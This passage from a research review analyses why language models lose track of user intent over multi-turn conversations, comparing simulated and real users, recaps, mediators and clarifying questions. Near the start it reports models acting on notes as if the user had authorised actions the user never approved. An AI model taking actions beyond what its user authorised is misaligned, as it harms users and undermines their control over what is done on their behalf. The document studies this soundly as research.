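This matters if the assistant later acts on its notes. Zhan and colleagues gave models notes with the source removed and a task that required the missing detail. Without the source, the models could not tell whether the user had authorised the action, and they took it in 50.3% of cases where the user never had and 49.4% of cases where the user had.

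These models can make the distinction, however. When the researchers marked the relevant content so that the models would keep it, the notes overstated its status in 55.8% of cases. When they also told the models to preserve who had said it and whether the user had endorsed it, the figure fell to 9.9%. Many of the errors therefore seem to occur because models don't record this information unless asked to.

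These results come from writing notes, which removes the original wording. In an ordinary chat, Maya's messages would still be in the transcript, and the model could see that she never agreed to Marlow's. The 17.8% is an average over seven kinds of content, only one of which is an assistant's suggestion recorded as the user's decision. It shows that the mistake occurs, but doesn't measure how often a model would make it within one conversation.

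A model can also misread the user's own words by treating something they are only considering as a fact. The grading instructions in *SaliMory* (2026), which describes a memory system for chat assistants, give the example of a user who is thinking about getting a dog. The note "User owns a dog" counts as an error. This example illustrates the error for the grader and doesn't measure how often models write such notes.

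### Examples copied as requirements

Maya mentioned Rossi's to show what she meant by "relaxed". A model could wrongly book Rossi's itself, or pick somewhere that shares a feature she didn't care about, such as the kind of food. There is very little evidence that models make this sort of mistake.

*Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes an assistant built to question physics students about their ideas. To show how a good question is structured, the developers put a worked example about two buses in outer space into the assistant's instructions. The assistant then kept bringing up deep space in unrelated conversations, apparently because it had copied the example's setting as well as its structure. The developers advise treating every example as if it were an instruction and choosing examples from the same setting as the intended output.

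That explanation is plausible, but it covers a single case and includes no counts or comparison with the example removed. The example also came from the developers and appeared in every conversation. A user's passing remark might have less influence, or more if it came just before the reply.

Models can pick up a pattern from as few as two examples. In a demonstration from *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025), the prompt contains two false subtractions, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, followed by the problem 8 − 3. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 11, treating the minus sign as a plus. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 5.

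But 11 is hard to call a mistake, because someone who writes two sums in which minus means plus probably wants the third done the same way. The four models' answer may therefore fit the request better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The demonstration shows that examples can override a strong habit, but it doesn't show that models copy parts of an example that the user didn't mean them to copy. A proper test would give a model the same request with and without an example such as Rossi's, and compare how often the answers include features the user never asked for.

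## Whether real conversations show the same losses

Most of the losses described so far were measured in conversations where a program played the user. How well these measurements match everyday use depends on how closely the program behaves like a person, and researchers disagree even about whether the measured losses are too large or too small.

Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse than those in their experiment, which they call a "benign testing ground." Their simulated user stays on topic, never misunderstands a term and never gives up in frustration. By the last message it has supplied everything the task requires, and the task always has a solution.

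*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same simulated user as passive and "lazy" because it doesn't correct the assistant's wrong assumptions. In the conversation about Andrew's pastries, the model invents a 250-calorie croissant and the user moves on to the next fact. A real person who had baked only rolls and muffins would probably have objected. The paper also cites research on web search, where people tend to rephrase a failed query until it works. If chat users are as persistent, some conversations that fail with the simulated user will succeed with real people.

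The objection applies even more strongly to the experiment by Tack and colleagues, in which the simulated user mostly follows a fixed script and can't react to anything the assistant says.

Liu and colleagues also objected that the facts could arrive in an illogical order. They reran four of the 2025 tasks with the facts in a sensible order. GPT-5.2 still fell from 92.7% to 48.5%, and two other models lost about 33 points each. The order of the messages therefore explains little of the loss, but the user in this rerun was as passive as before.

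Both readings could be partly right. Real people may correct the assistant more than the simulated user does, which would raise scores, but they may also leave out more of the information the assistant needs, which would lower them.

### How often real requests are incomplete

Laban and Hayashi cite a finding by Herlihy and colleagues (2024) that minor and severe underspecification are equally common in public chat logs. This doesn't establish how many requests are underspecified overall.

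Recorded coding sessions give a rough idea of how much developers leave out of their opening requests. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) sorted 58 real sessions by how much the opening request contained. In 32, the request stated at most two of the conditions the finished work had to meet. In 23 sessions, the developer also made at least one request that depended on something that happened during the session, such as a test failing.

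The 2025 experiment always has a complete instruction to compare with, but in these sessions nobody could have written one at the start. The counts are approximate because language models extracted the conditions from the transcripts. The sessions also had more problems than average, because the researchers kept only those in which the developer had objected to something the agent did.

### How often real users correct the assistant

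The largest body of evidence on corrections comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected almost 18,000 coding sessions, with 229,000 user messages, from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. A language model labelled the messages.

In the sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers pushed back after 45.7% of turns by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. They interrupted it in another 4.5%. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

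In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step had been to finish its plan and prepare to start work, though this step makes up only 0.1% of its actions overall. In these cases, the developers apparently read the plan, saw something they didn't want and stopped the agent before it changed any code.

So at least some real users are far from passive. But the 46% figure doesn't measure how often agents misunderstand people, because an agent can understand a request and still write code that doesn't run. The "correction" label also covers messages where the developer gives information for the first time, so some of what counts as pushback is a developer adding a detail late.

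Complete changes of goal were much rarer. The labelling model classified the developer as redirecting the goal partway in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote virtually all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. The most common type was the developer who keeps a stable goal and repeatedly corrects how the agent pursues it. Switching tasks did the most damage on maths and databases in the experiment by Tack and colleagues, but it may account for a fairly small share of the problems in real coding work.

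Despite the pushback, 87.5% of sessions were rated at least 50 out of 100 for success. This suggests people often get an acceptable result by correcting the agent, but the figure is probably too high because the dataset excludes sessions where the developer gave up and threw the work away. Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average rating of 73.2 would drop to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had ended that way and scored zero.

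Developers can also catch mistakes more easily than most chat users, because they can run a program and see it fail. Maya can't test a booking request before she sends it, so if the assistant has written Thursday instead of Wednesday, she has to notice that herself. Users could therefore correct the assistant much less often in ordinary chats than in these logs, which come from early adopters working on public software.

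### People and simulated users on the same tasks

Two studies replaced the simulated user with people and kept everything else the same. Both used τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles customer-service requests such as changing a flight or returning an order.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 tasks. Its index of similarity, from 0 to 100, combines measures of behaviour, task success and customer feedback. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-4o-mini, which played the user in the 2025 experiment, scored 72.1.

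The simulators were more cooperative than people and gave complete information earlier. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting, which fits the description by Liu and colleagues. Yet assistants succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real ones. In this test, the simulators' cooperation and early information helped the assistants more than the lack of objections hurt them.

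That result seems to favour Laban and Hayashi, but part of it may not apply to their 2025 experiment. A τ-bench simulator can make the task easier by giving the whole request at the start, which their simulated user couldn't do.

The other study found a smaller and less regular difference. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six success rates with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%. The assistant's average success rate was therefore 50% with the simulator, compared with 45.2% with human participants in the United States.

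The assistant did worse with people than with the simulator on easier tasks, but better on harder ones. With people, it succeeded in 39.0% of runs on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% with the simulator, and in 30.8% on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator. Chance may explain some of the second result, because the researchers chose those tasks after only five failed runs, and a few more runs might have produced a success. Chance doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, though the drop was measured on only three tasks.

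The choice of simulator changed the assistant's success rate by more than the average gap of five points. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. With real people, it succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a single figure for "real users" would hide large differences between groups.

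Both studies show how simulated customers differ from people once a conversation is under way. Neither measured the loss caused by spreading a request over several messages, because neither included a version with the whole request in one message.

### A simulator trained on real messages

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the 2025 experiment and shares two of its researchers. The team trained a model called UserLM-8b on about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. They then used 65 maths and programming tasks in the style of the 2025 experiment, kept GPT-4o as the assistant, and changed only which model played the user.

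| Measure | GPT-4o-mini as user | GPT-4o as user | UserLM-8b as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's score (%) | 73.2 | 74.6 | 57.4 |
| Repeats required information (%) | 31.8 | 9.4 | 54.3 |
| Adds demands that were not in the task (%) | 9.5 | 1.1 | 43.8 |
| Range of conversation lengths (turns) | 3.7–5.7 | 4.0–5.4 | 2.1–6.7 |

The assistant scored about 17 points lower when UserLM-8b played the user than when GPT-4o did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score a more realistic estimate of how assistants perform. If they are right, the result would support the view that the 2025 experiment was too easy.

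But some of those 17 points probably don't come from the assistant misunderstanding the user. UserLM-8b revealed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for the other two, so the assistant had less to work with. UserLM-8b also made up requirements, for example that a function should be called "rabbit". If the grader checks for the original name, an assistant that uses "rabbit" as asked will fail.

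It is also unclear whether UserLM-8b behaves more like a person, though its messages look more human than GPT-4o's. An AI-text detector gave them an average score of 80% for being human, compared with 90% for real messages and 3% for GPT-4o's. When the assistant suggested doing something else, UserLM-8b kept to its goal 95% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 71% of the time.

In the customer-service comparison, however, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 on the index of Zhou and colleagues, ten points below GPT-4o-mini. It was closer to people in how it reacted to errors (80.0 against 73.7) but much further from them in how it shared information (50.8 against 84.7). The difference in task could explain this. But if UserLM-8b also shares information too erratically in maths and programming, the low scores obtained with it exaggerate the difficulty of real conversations.

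### Where passivity comes from

SWE-WhatIf also tested how well simulators reproduce what particular users did. Kim and colleagues had each simulator write the user's next message in 89 recorded coding sessions, and had a language model rate how similar it was to the real one. They also let the simulators respond to new agents and had a language model look for mistakes, such as letting an agent continue where the real user had stepped in.

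| Simulator | What it works from | Similarity to the real message (0–100) | Too passive at least once (% of sessions) | Made a request too early at least once (% of sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-prompted | The user's goals | 26.3 | 1.7 | 77.5 |
| SWE-Interact | The same goals, revealed one at a time | 35.0 | 3.4 | 53.4 |
| SWE-Together | The real user's messages, each sent when it fits | 51.3 | 96.1 | 12.9 |
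| SWE-WhatIf | The user's goals and the reasons behind each objection | 53.2 | 5.6 | 33.1 |

The simulated user in SWE-Together was passive in almost every session because its script contained no suitable reply when a new agent did something unexpected. The 2025 simulated user was similarly limited because it could only reword the facts on its list. It could not say, for example, that Andrew never baked a croissant. The simulated user in SWE-Interact also reveals its requirements one by one, but it can improvise and was rarely passive. Passivity therefore seems to come more from the fixed script than from giving information in pieces.

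These percentages are higher than they would be in ordinary use. Every session came from a user who had objected to something, and in half of the new sessions the researchers told the agent to repeat the actions that had caused the objection.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) compares simulated users with people in 909 conversations about maths tutoring and writing documents. When the simulators received a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with human ratings. That is good enough for many comparisons between assistants, but it doesn't show how large the loss is, because a simulator that made every assistant look 20 points worse would still rank them in the same order.

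### What carries over to everyday use

Models almost certainly lose track of what users want in real conversations too. Huang and colleagues found signs of this in real chats, where some of GPT-5.2's replies carried over errors from its earlier ones. In the coding logs, agents rarely ask questions, and users often have to correct them.

The average loss of 39% doesn't predict how large the loss will be in real conversations. Many messages in those real chats didn't depend on earlier ones. Real users can also object, or abandon a conversation that is going badly and start again. Laban and Hayashi mention users of the coding tool Cursor who say they open new conversations whenever they can.

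The single-message baseline would also change with real users. The 2025 experiment compares conversations with carefully written benchmark instructions, but a person asked to put everything in one message would forget things. The single-message score would then be lower, so the loss from having a conversation might be smaller, even if real conversations go worse than simulated ones.

The evidence so far supports Liu and colleagues' claim that the simulated user is too passive. It is still unclear whether this makes the measured loss too large, because real users also leave out facts that the simulated user always supplies.

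A study with people could separate these effects using the 2025 tasks. The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four groups and give them the facts as a picture or a table, so they couldn't copy the wording.

| Group | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Single message | Write the whole request at once, in their own words |
| Pieces only | Give one fact per message and say nothing else |
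| Pieces with corrections | Give one fact per message, but also object to anything the assistant gets wrong |
| Free conversation | Talk as they like and stop when they are satisfied |

The researchers would score the last answer in the first three groups and the answer the participant accepts in free conversation. They would also record whether each participant had supplied every necessary fact, to distinguish omissions from misunderstandings. They would need about 330 conversations per group to reliably detect a difference between 65% and 75%, and more if each person did several tasks. Such a study would be larger than the one by Zhou and colleagues, but feasible.

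If the people who could make corrections did nearly as well as those who wrote a single message, while the "pieces only" group did much worse, the passive user would explain most of the 2025 loss. If people in free conversation did worse than the "pieces only" group, Laban and Hayashi would be right that their experiment understates the problem. Corrections might also help a lot while free conversation still went badly because people left facts out. An assistant that asked for the missing facts would then help more than one that was only better at accepting corrections.

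## Restating or rewriting the request

If a model does badly because the requirements are scattered through a conversation, the obvious remedy is to gather them in one place. The user or the application can repeat them, or a second model can rewrite the conversation as one request. None of these methods requires retraining the model, and most of them help. How much they help seems to depend on whether the old conversation remains in the model's context.

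### Repeating what the user has said

Laban and Hayashi tested two kinds of repetition on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, using the four tasks with right or wrong answers. In RECAP, the sharded conversation runs as usual, and the user then sends one extra message that restates everything she has said. In SNOWBALL, she restates all her earlier messages each time she adds a new one.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
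|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction (FULL) | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Pieces joined into one message (CONCAT) | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces spread over several messages (SHARDED) | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Repetition in every message (SNOWBALL) | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One recap at the end (RECAP) | 66.5 | 76.6 |

To compare remedies, it helps to work out how much of the loss each one recovers:

share recovered = (score with the remedy − SHARDED) / (FULL − SHARDED)

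A final recap recovers 52% of the loss for GPT-4o (17.5 / 33.9) and 44% for GPT-4o-mini. Repetition in every message (SNOWBALL) recovers 18% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini. Laban and Hayashi say that SNOWBALL recovers 15–20%, which is right for GPT-4o but too low for GPT-4o-mini.

The RECAP figures make recaps look more useful than they would be in practice. Laban and Hayashi point out that an application can't know which message will be the last, so it can't save its recap for the end. The recap also gives the model an extra attempt, and because they score each conversation by its best attempt, this can turn a failure into a success but not the reverse. A message saying only "please try again" might have produced some of the same gain, but the experiment didn't test this.

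SNOWBALL allows the same number of attempts as SHARDED, so it is the fairer test of repetition. But it makes conversations longer, because each message repeats all the earlier pieces of the request. For a request in five pieces, the user sends fifteen pieces in total (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) instead of five.

Copying out every message also works only while everything the user has said still applies. If an application did this for Maya's work dinner, it would repeat Thursday, Rossi's and the party of twelve along with the requirements that still apply.

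### A correct recap after a change of task

Tack and colleagues tried a recap that leaves out obsolete details, which they call an oracle recap. Their simulator has access to the user's real goal at every turn, so it can add a correct statement of that goal to each message after the first. For example, when the user switches from asking for a list of customers to asking for a count, the recap includes the new task and the three conditions from her earlier messages.

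They also tested a simpler version, the prompt recap, which adds a fixed sentence to each message after the first. The sentence asks the model to list all the conditions that apply before answering, but the model has to work out the goal for itself.

GPT 5.5 answered 80% of the database questions correctly when each came in one complete message, and 65% after two task switches. The oracle recap raised that to 75%. The prompt recap also helped, but less. A weaker model may not benefit from the prompt recap. When StateWise gave Llama 3.1 8B a similar instruction, the model's lists were almost never right and it followed fewer constraints than before.

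Tack and colleagues stress that even the oracle recap did not reach 80% in any of their scenarios. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a five-point gap on 100 questions could easily be chance. All the scenarios also share the same questions and the same 80% baseline, so if GPT 5.5 was a little lucky on the complete messages, every scenario would appear to fall short.

If the gap is real, the old conversation is a likely cause. The recap lists the conditions that apply, but the transcript still contains the database queries the model wrote for the earlier task. A model that edits one of those queries instead of writing a new one can leave in a condition or column that no longer belongs, even if it has interpreted the request correctly.

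The recap's wording may also do some harm. The simulator builds the recap from the query in the answer key, which produces odd sentences such as "Among the account opened, how many customers are there?" Sending the same recap in a new conversation would show whether the wording or the old conversation is causing the problem.

### Starting a new conversation

Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one and put the whole request in the first message. A user who doesn't want to write it all out can ask the model to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and paste the result into the new conversation.

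GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the pieces of the request joined together in a new conversation (the CONCAT condition), but 76.6 when it received a recap of the same facts at the end of an existing one.

The difference is clearer among conversations that had failed. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of its sharded conversations. Each conversation keeps its best attempt, so the recap's 17.5-point gain came entirely from these failures, and it corrected 43% of them. When GPT-4o gets the joined pieces in a new conversation, it fails only 9.1% of the time. Even if all of those failures were on instructions that had also failed in the sharded conversations, a new conversation would correct 31.8 points, or 78% of the original failures. For GPT-4o-mini, the recap corrected 32% of failures, and a new conversation would correct at least 69%.

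A new conversation removes the model's old replies and puts all the requirements into one message. The next table shows how much of the loss each combination of these changes recovers. The figure for removing replies alone comes from the September 2026 test that replaced old replies with "Acknowledged". That test used other models and all six tasks, so the comparison is rough.

| | Requirements spread over several messages | All requirements in the latest message |
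|---|---|---|
| Old replies in view | 0% (the SHARDED baseline) | 18–31% (SNOWBALL) |
| Old replies removed | About 15% | 93–94% (CONCAT) |

Neither change does much alone, but together they recover nearly all of the lost performance. Perhaps a model treats a series of short messages as small updates to an answer, even when that answer isn't in its context, while one complete message prompts it to solve the problem from the beginning. Testing this guess would require running the same models with neither change, with each change alone, and with both.

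The advice to ask the model for a summary has less evidence behind it. The researchers wrote the list in CONCAT, so it is correct, but a model that has already confused its own assumptions with the user's requirements may include both in its summary. The user can at least read the summary before she uses it, and she would have a good chance of noticing if it had Maya's dinner on Thursday.

Starting again also throws away useful work, such as a nearly finished program. Laban and Hayashi call their advice cumbersome and see it as a stopgap until models improve.

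### Condensing the history automatically

An application could do some of this without involving the user. *MT-OSC*, by Singh, Tu and colleagues at the software company Oracle, describes a system that shortens the conversation as it goes along. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

The system works in three steps:

1. After four exchanges, a language model (Llama 3.3 70B) rewrites them as a single exchange, with one user message and one reply. Handwritten examples in its prompt show when to keep the user's exact words, when to merge several messages and when to drop something irrelevant.
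2. A simple rule can block the rewrite. If the user supplied more than 1,000 tokens in those four turns and the assistant's replies overlap by more than 20% in the new words they introduce, the full text stays, because the conversation may be too dense to shorten safely.
3. From the sixth message on, the chat model receives the condensed exchange plus the most recent full one. The process repeats as more exchanges accumulate.

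The rewriting happens in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait for it. (The paper's formula for the second step has the rule the wrong way round, but the results fit the description given here.)

Singh and colleagues tested the system on 752 conversations from ten datasets, including the six sharded tasks from 2025. Condensing clearly shortened the history in six of the ten datasets. The table shows five of these, plus the database task, where the history barely changed. It omits the sixth, in which the model has to refine its answers, because the score changed by only 0.04 on a ten-point scale.

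| Dataset | Score with full history | Score with MT-OSC | Average history length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 81.1% | 86.8% | 165 → 124 |
| Maths | 83.5% | 84.8% | 1,260 → 354 |
| Code | 74.7% | 77.3% | 539 → 272 |
| Databases | 77.0% | 79.4% | 105 → 104 |
| Recalling earlier material | 94.2% | 92.2% | 1,258 → 562 |
| Expanding on a topic | 8.6 out of 10 | 7.9 out of 10 | 873 → 648 |

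Singh and colleagues' own statistical test doesn't support their claim that the system consistently narrows the gap between single messages and conversations. Across the ten datasets, the reduction in length was reliable (p = 0.009), but the difference in performance was not (p = 0.118). On databases, the score rose by 2.5 points although the history was practically the same, so the similar gains on code and maths may also be noise.

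There was also less performance to recover than in the 2025 experiment. With the full history, Llama 3.3 70B scored 77% on sharded database tasks in this experiment, compared with 35% in the 2025 one. The two may differ in their scoring or choice of conversations. The share of the loss that the system recovers can't be calculated without scores for complete single messages.

The results show that condensing can shorten a long transcript by up to 72% with little harm on most tasks, which saves money and time, but they don't show that it helps a model recover a user's goal after losing track of it. One reason may be that MT-OSC keeps a shortened version of the assistant's replies, including any wrong assumptions that survive the rewrite. It also does nothing before the sixth message, and most of the 2025 instructions have only three to five pieces.

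*ACR* (2026) describes a more selective approach, in which a model learns when to intervene and which of several operations to apply to the conversation history. It reports better results than existing methods while using fewer tokens.

### The argument that models answer for an average user

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the whole problem, and a remedy based on it. They argue that models fail in conversations because they misjudge what the user means, and that their ability to do the task is unaffected. They write the chance of a response R, given the conversation so far C, as

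P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

where the sum runs over every goal I that the user might have. P(I | C) is the probability that the model settles on a particular goal after reading the conversation, and P(R | I) is the probability that it gives this response once it has settled on that goal. Suppose a model reads the user correctly half the time and solves 90% of the tasks it reads correctly. It will then succeed about 45% of the time (0.5 × 0.9), leaving aside lucky answers to the wrong question.

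Models do well on complete instructions, so Liu and colleagues conclude that models can carry out the tasks but do worse over several messages because they misunderstand what the user wants. People leave things out, and different people can mean different things by the same words. Liu and colleagues argue that when the messages don't settle the question, a model assumes what an average user would mean. If the user then moves on without correcting it, the model may take that as confirmation.

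On this view, an early guess is a sensible response to training that rewards helpfulness and penalizes evasive answers. Liu and colleagues also claim that larger models or better training can't solve the problem alone, because the missing information, how this particular user tends to express herself, isn't in the conversation.

The account fits the start of a conversation well. When Llama 3.1 8B had to count the calories in Andrew's pastries before being told what he had baked, it made up a plausible selection, roughly what an average baker might make.

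It doesn't explain why the model is still wrong at the end. By the last message of a sharded conversation, the user has stated every requirement, and models solve the task when they receive the same pieces joined together. If U stands for all the user's messages, A for the assistant's replies and H for uncertainty about the goal, then

H(I | U, A) ≤ H(I | U) ≈ 0

The right-hand side is close to zero because models usually answer correctly when they see only the user's messages in one block. The inequality holds because extra text can't, on average, remove information about the goal. So the full transcript contains everything needed to identify what the user wants, but the model fails to use it. This argument doesn't rule out a better-trained model using that information.

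The claim about missing information could still be true of real conversations, where users may never mention an important detail. But the 2025 benchmark can't test it, because the same small model plays the user in every conversation, so there are no individual habits for the assistant to learn.

The formula also assumes that once a model has settled on a goal, the rest of the conversation no longer affects its answer. This is hard to reconcile with models that can state a requirement and still break it, and with models that keep editing an old solution after the user has corrected it.

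### The 60% figure

Liu and colleagues re-analyse the 2025 results to support the idea that all models have the same picture of an average user. They report that performance falls by about 60% for every model, whatever its size, and take this as a sign of a common cause.

The 60% is the share of performance that models kept, since the average loss was 39%. The mistake probably comes from the 2025 preprint, where Laban and Hayashi describe the shares kept as performance drops in the caption of their main table. The three models in the new experiment by Liu and colleagues also lost less than 60% (36%, 38% and 47%).

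Even after this correction, strong and weak models lose similar shares of their performance. This may be because they have a common picture of the average user, but they were also tested on the same conversations and trained in similar ways. A common picture is harder to reconcile with the results for individual tasks, because models that did equally well on complete action tasks, such as Command A and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could score very differently on the sharded versions.

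### Rewriting the conversation as one request

Liu and colleagues propose a mediator, a language model that sits between the user and the assistant. It reads the whole conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice. The assistant receives only that request, as if it were the first message of a new conversation.

The mediator follows a short list of rules drawn from past failures. For five instructions from each task, the researchers took a sharded conversation in which the model had failed and paired it with the complete instruction, which the model had solved. Another language model, the refiner, compared the two and wrote general rules for turning such a conversation into a complete instruction. In real use, the successful instruction in each pair would come from a user who kept rephrasing until it worked.

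Liu and colleagues tested the mediator on the four right-or-wrong tasks from 2025, leaving out the instructions that had supplied the rules.

| Model | Complete instruction | Sharded | Sharded, with mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (with reasoning) | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

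(Liu and colleagues give 92.7 for GPT-5.2 on complete instructions, but the mean of its four task scores is 91.1.)

The mediator's gains differed a lot between tasks. On the actions task, it added 40 to 46 points and recovered 74% to 92% of the loss. On the database task, it recovered only 32% to 47% of the loss and left all three models at least 27 points below their scores for complete instructions.

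Results also became more consistent, with the gap between a model's best and worst of five runs narrowing by 14 to 17 points on average. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that ambiguity had caused the inconsistency. But on tasks with right or wrong answers, a model that succeeds more than half the time will usually look more consistent as its average rises, so the narrower gap adds little evidence beyond the average scores.

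### What the comparisons rule out

Liu and colleagues also compared the mediator with two simpler methods on GPT-4o-mini. A plain summary of the conversation raised the average score from 53.6 to 54.7 but lowered the database score from 52.5 to 44.9. Mem0, a memory system that stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them when they seem relevant, raised the average to 56.5, while the mediator raised it to 73.9.

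Liu and colleagues conclude that remembering facts isn't the same as understanding what the user wants. The result for Mem0 supports this, since the facts were already in the transcript and retrieving them again made little difference. The result for summaries is harder to interpret, because a good summary of the user's requirements should look much like the mediator's output, and the paper doesn't explain whether the assistant still saw the old conversation next to the summary. If it did, the comparison may mostly show the benefit of removing that conversation.

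In another test, they put the raw pairs of failed and successful requests into the mediator's prompt instead of the rules. Accuracy was about the same, but the prompts used 3.6 times as many tokens and so cost more.

The most useful comparison would be with plain joining, where a program copies the user's messages into one list and sends it to the assistant in a new conversation. Liu and colleagues don't report a result under that name. They do include a baseline called "Oracle", which the mediator beats, but they never define it. A rough comparison is still possible because the 2025 experiment tested GPT-4o-mini on the same four tasks, and its average for complete instructions was 86.8, almost identical to Liu and colleagues' 86.9.

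| Task | Pieces joined, 2025 | Mediator, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| Databases | 90.7 | 65.3 |
| Actions | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| Maths | 88.0 | 77.7 |
| Average | 84.4 | 73.9 |

Simply joining the pieces (CONCAT) does as well as the mediator on code and better on everything else, by 25 points on databases. The comparison slightly favours CONCAT, because it uses the researchers' tidy pieces, while the mediator works from the simulated user's rewording of them. But the simulated user nearly always passed on each piece correctly, so the rewording is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The mediator seems to lose or distort some of the requirements as it rewrites them.

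So most of the mediator's benefit on this benchmark probably comes from giving the assistant one complete request and no old replies, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do. The published examples of its rules support this, because they would suit any maths problem and none concerns the habits of a particular user. Under these rules, the mediator should collect all the numbers and relationships the user gave, ignore the assistant's replies, put everything in a logical order and end with the question.

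A mediator could do better than simply joining the user's messages when some of what the user said no longer applies. Joining Maya's messages would produce a request with two different days in it, while a good mediator would keep only Wednesday. This is a strong reason to use a mediator, but Liu and colleagues tested theirs only on conversations in which everything the user says still applies.

### When the rewritten request is wrong

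Some of the learned rules could do harm outside the benchmark. Liu and colleagues give the example of a rule that a user who hasn't explicitly approved a solution isn't satisfied with it. This is always true in the 2025 set-up, because the conversation ends as soon as the model gives a correct answer, but real users often accept an answer silently and move on.

The rule to ignore the assistant's replies is also risky. Suppose the assistant had proposed Marlow's and Maya had answered "yes, book that one". The restaurant's name would appear only in the assistant's message, so a mediator that followed the rule strictly would leave it out.

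An assistant without a mediator that misreads a message still has the original words and may correct itself later. With a mediator, the assistant sees only the rewritten request. If that request gives the wrong day for a booking, the assistant can't find the right one, however capable it is. The mediator rereads the conversation at each turn, so it can correct the mistake later, but by then the assistant may already have sent the booking.

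Maya wouldn't see the mistake either, because the mediator's rewrite is hidden from her. The application could show it to her before acting on it, which would add a short delay but let her correct the day herself. Liu and colleagues didn't test this, but it would suit tasks like bookings, where undoing a mistake takes much longer than reading a short request.

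## Asking before answering

Recaps and rewrites can only include what the user has already said. Maya never mentions what time her work dinner starts, so the assistant has to guess or ask her.

### Four ways to respond to an incomplete request

The assistant could write 7 pm into the booking request without comment, write 7 pm and tell Maya it assumed that time, ask her for the time, or wait for her to say more.

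A reply can also combine answering with asking. In *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a test for assistants that search documents, the reference answers to vague questions depend on how many meanings are plausible. If there are two or three, the assistant says a little about each and asks which one the user meant. If there are four to eight, it only lists them, and if there are more, it just asks for clarification.

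Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior, the assistant should weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking. In the wording that *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, the assistant should normally attempt the task and mention what further information would help. The exceptions are requests where the downsides of a wrong guess would be too great, the user's meaning is completely unclear, or the task is too hard to complete with what the user has given. So a model that guesses may be doing what its developer intended.

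### When a question is worth the user's time

Suppose a question costs Maya half a minute. Correcting a wrong time in a draft takes her one minute, but if she sends the request with the wrong time in it, sorting things out takes twenty. She spots a silent mistake in the draft half the time, and nine times out of ten if the assistant points out its assumption, which takes her a tenth of a minute to read. These numbers are invented, but they show how the choice works. If p is the chance that 7 pm is right, the expected costs in minutes are

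silent guess = (1 − p) × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20) = 10.5 × (1 − p)

stated guess = 0.1 + (1 − p) × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20) = 0.1 + 2.9 × (1 − p)

question = 0.5

| What the assistant does | 80% sure of 7 pm | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 2.10 | 1.05 | **0.11** |
| States its guess | 0.68 | **0.39** | 0.13 |
| Asks | **0.50** | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Asking takes the least time when the assistant is less than about 86% sure of its guess. If the assistant sends the request itself, Maya has no draft to check and every wrong guess wastes twenty minutes, so it should ask unless it is more than 97.5% sure.

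The table assumes that her answer always puts a wrong guess right. If it does so only in a share r of cases, and a wrong guess costs L and a question costs c, asking beats a silent guess when

r × (1 − p) × L > c

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant that makes this kind of calculation before each reply. A language model proposes several goals the user might have and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answer to a question, estimates how much that answer would improve the next action, and subtracts a penalty for asking. REVOIR asks only if the result is better than acting immediately.

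In simulated cooking tasks where the user has unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR only matched an assistant that always asks, but it asked about an eleventh as many questions.

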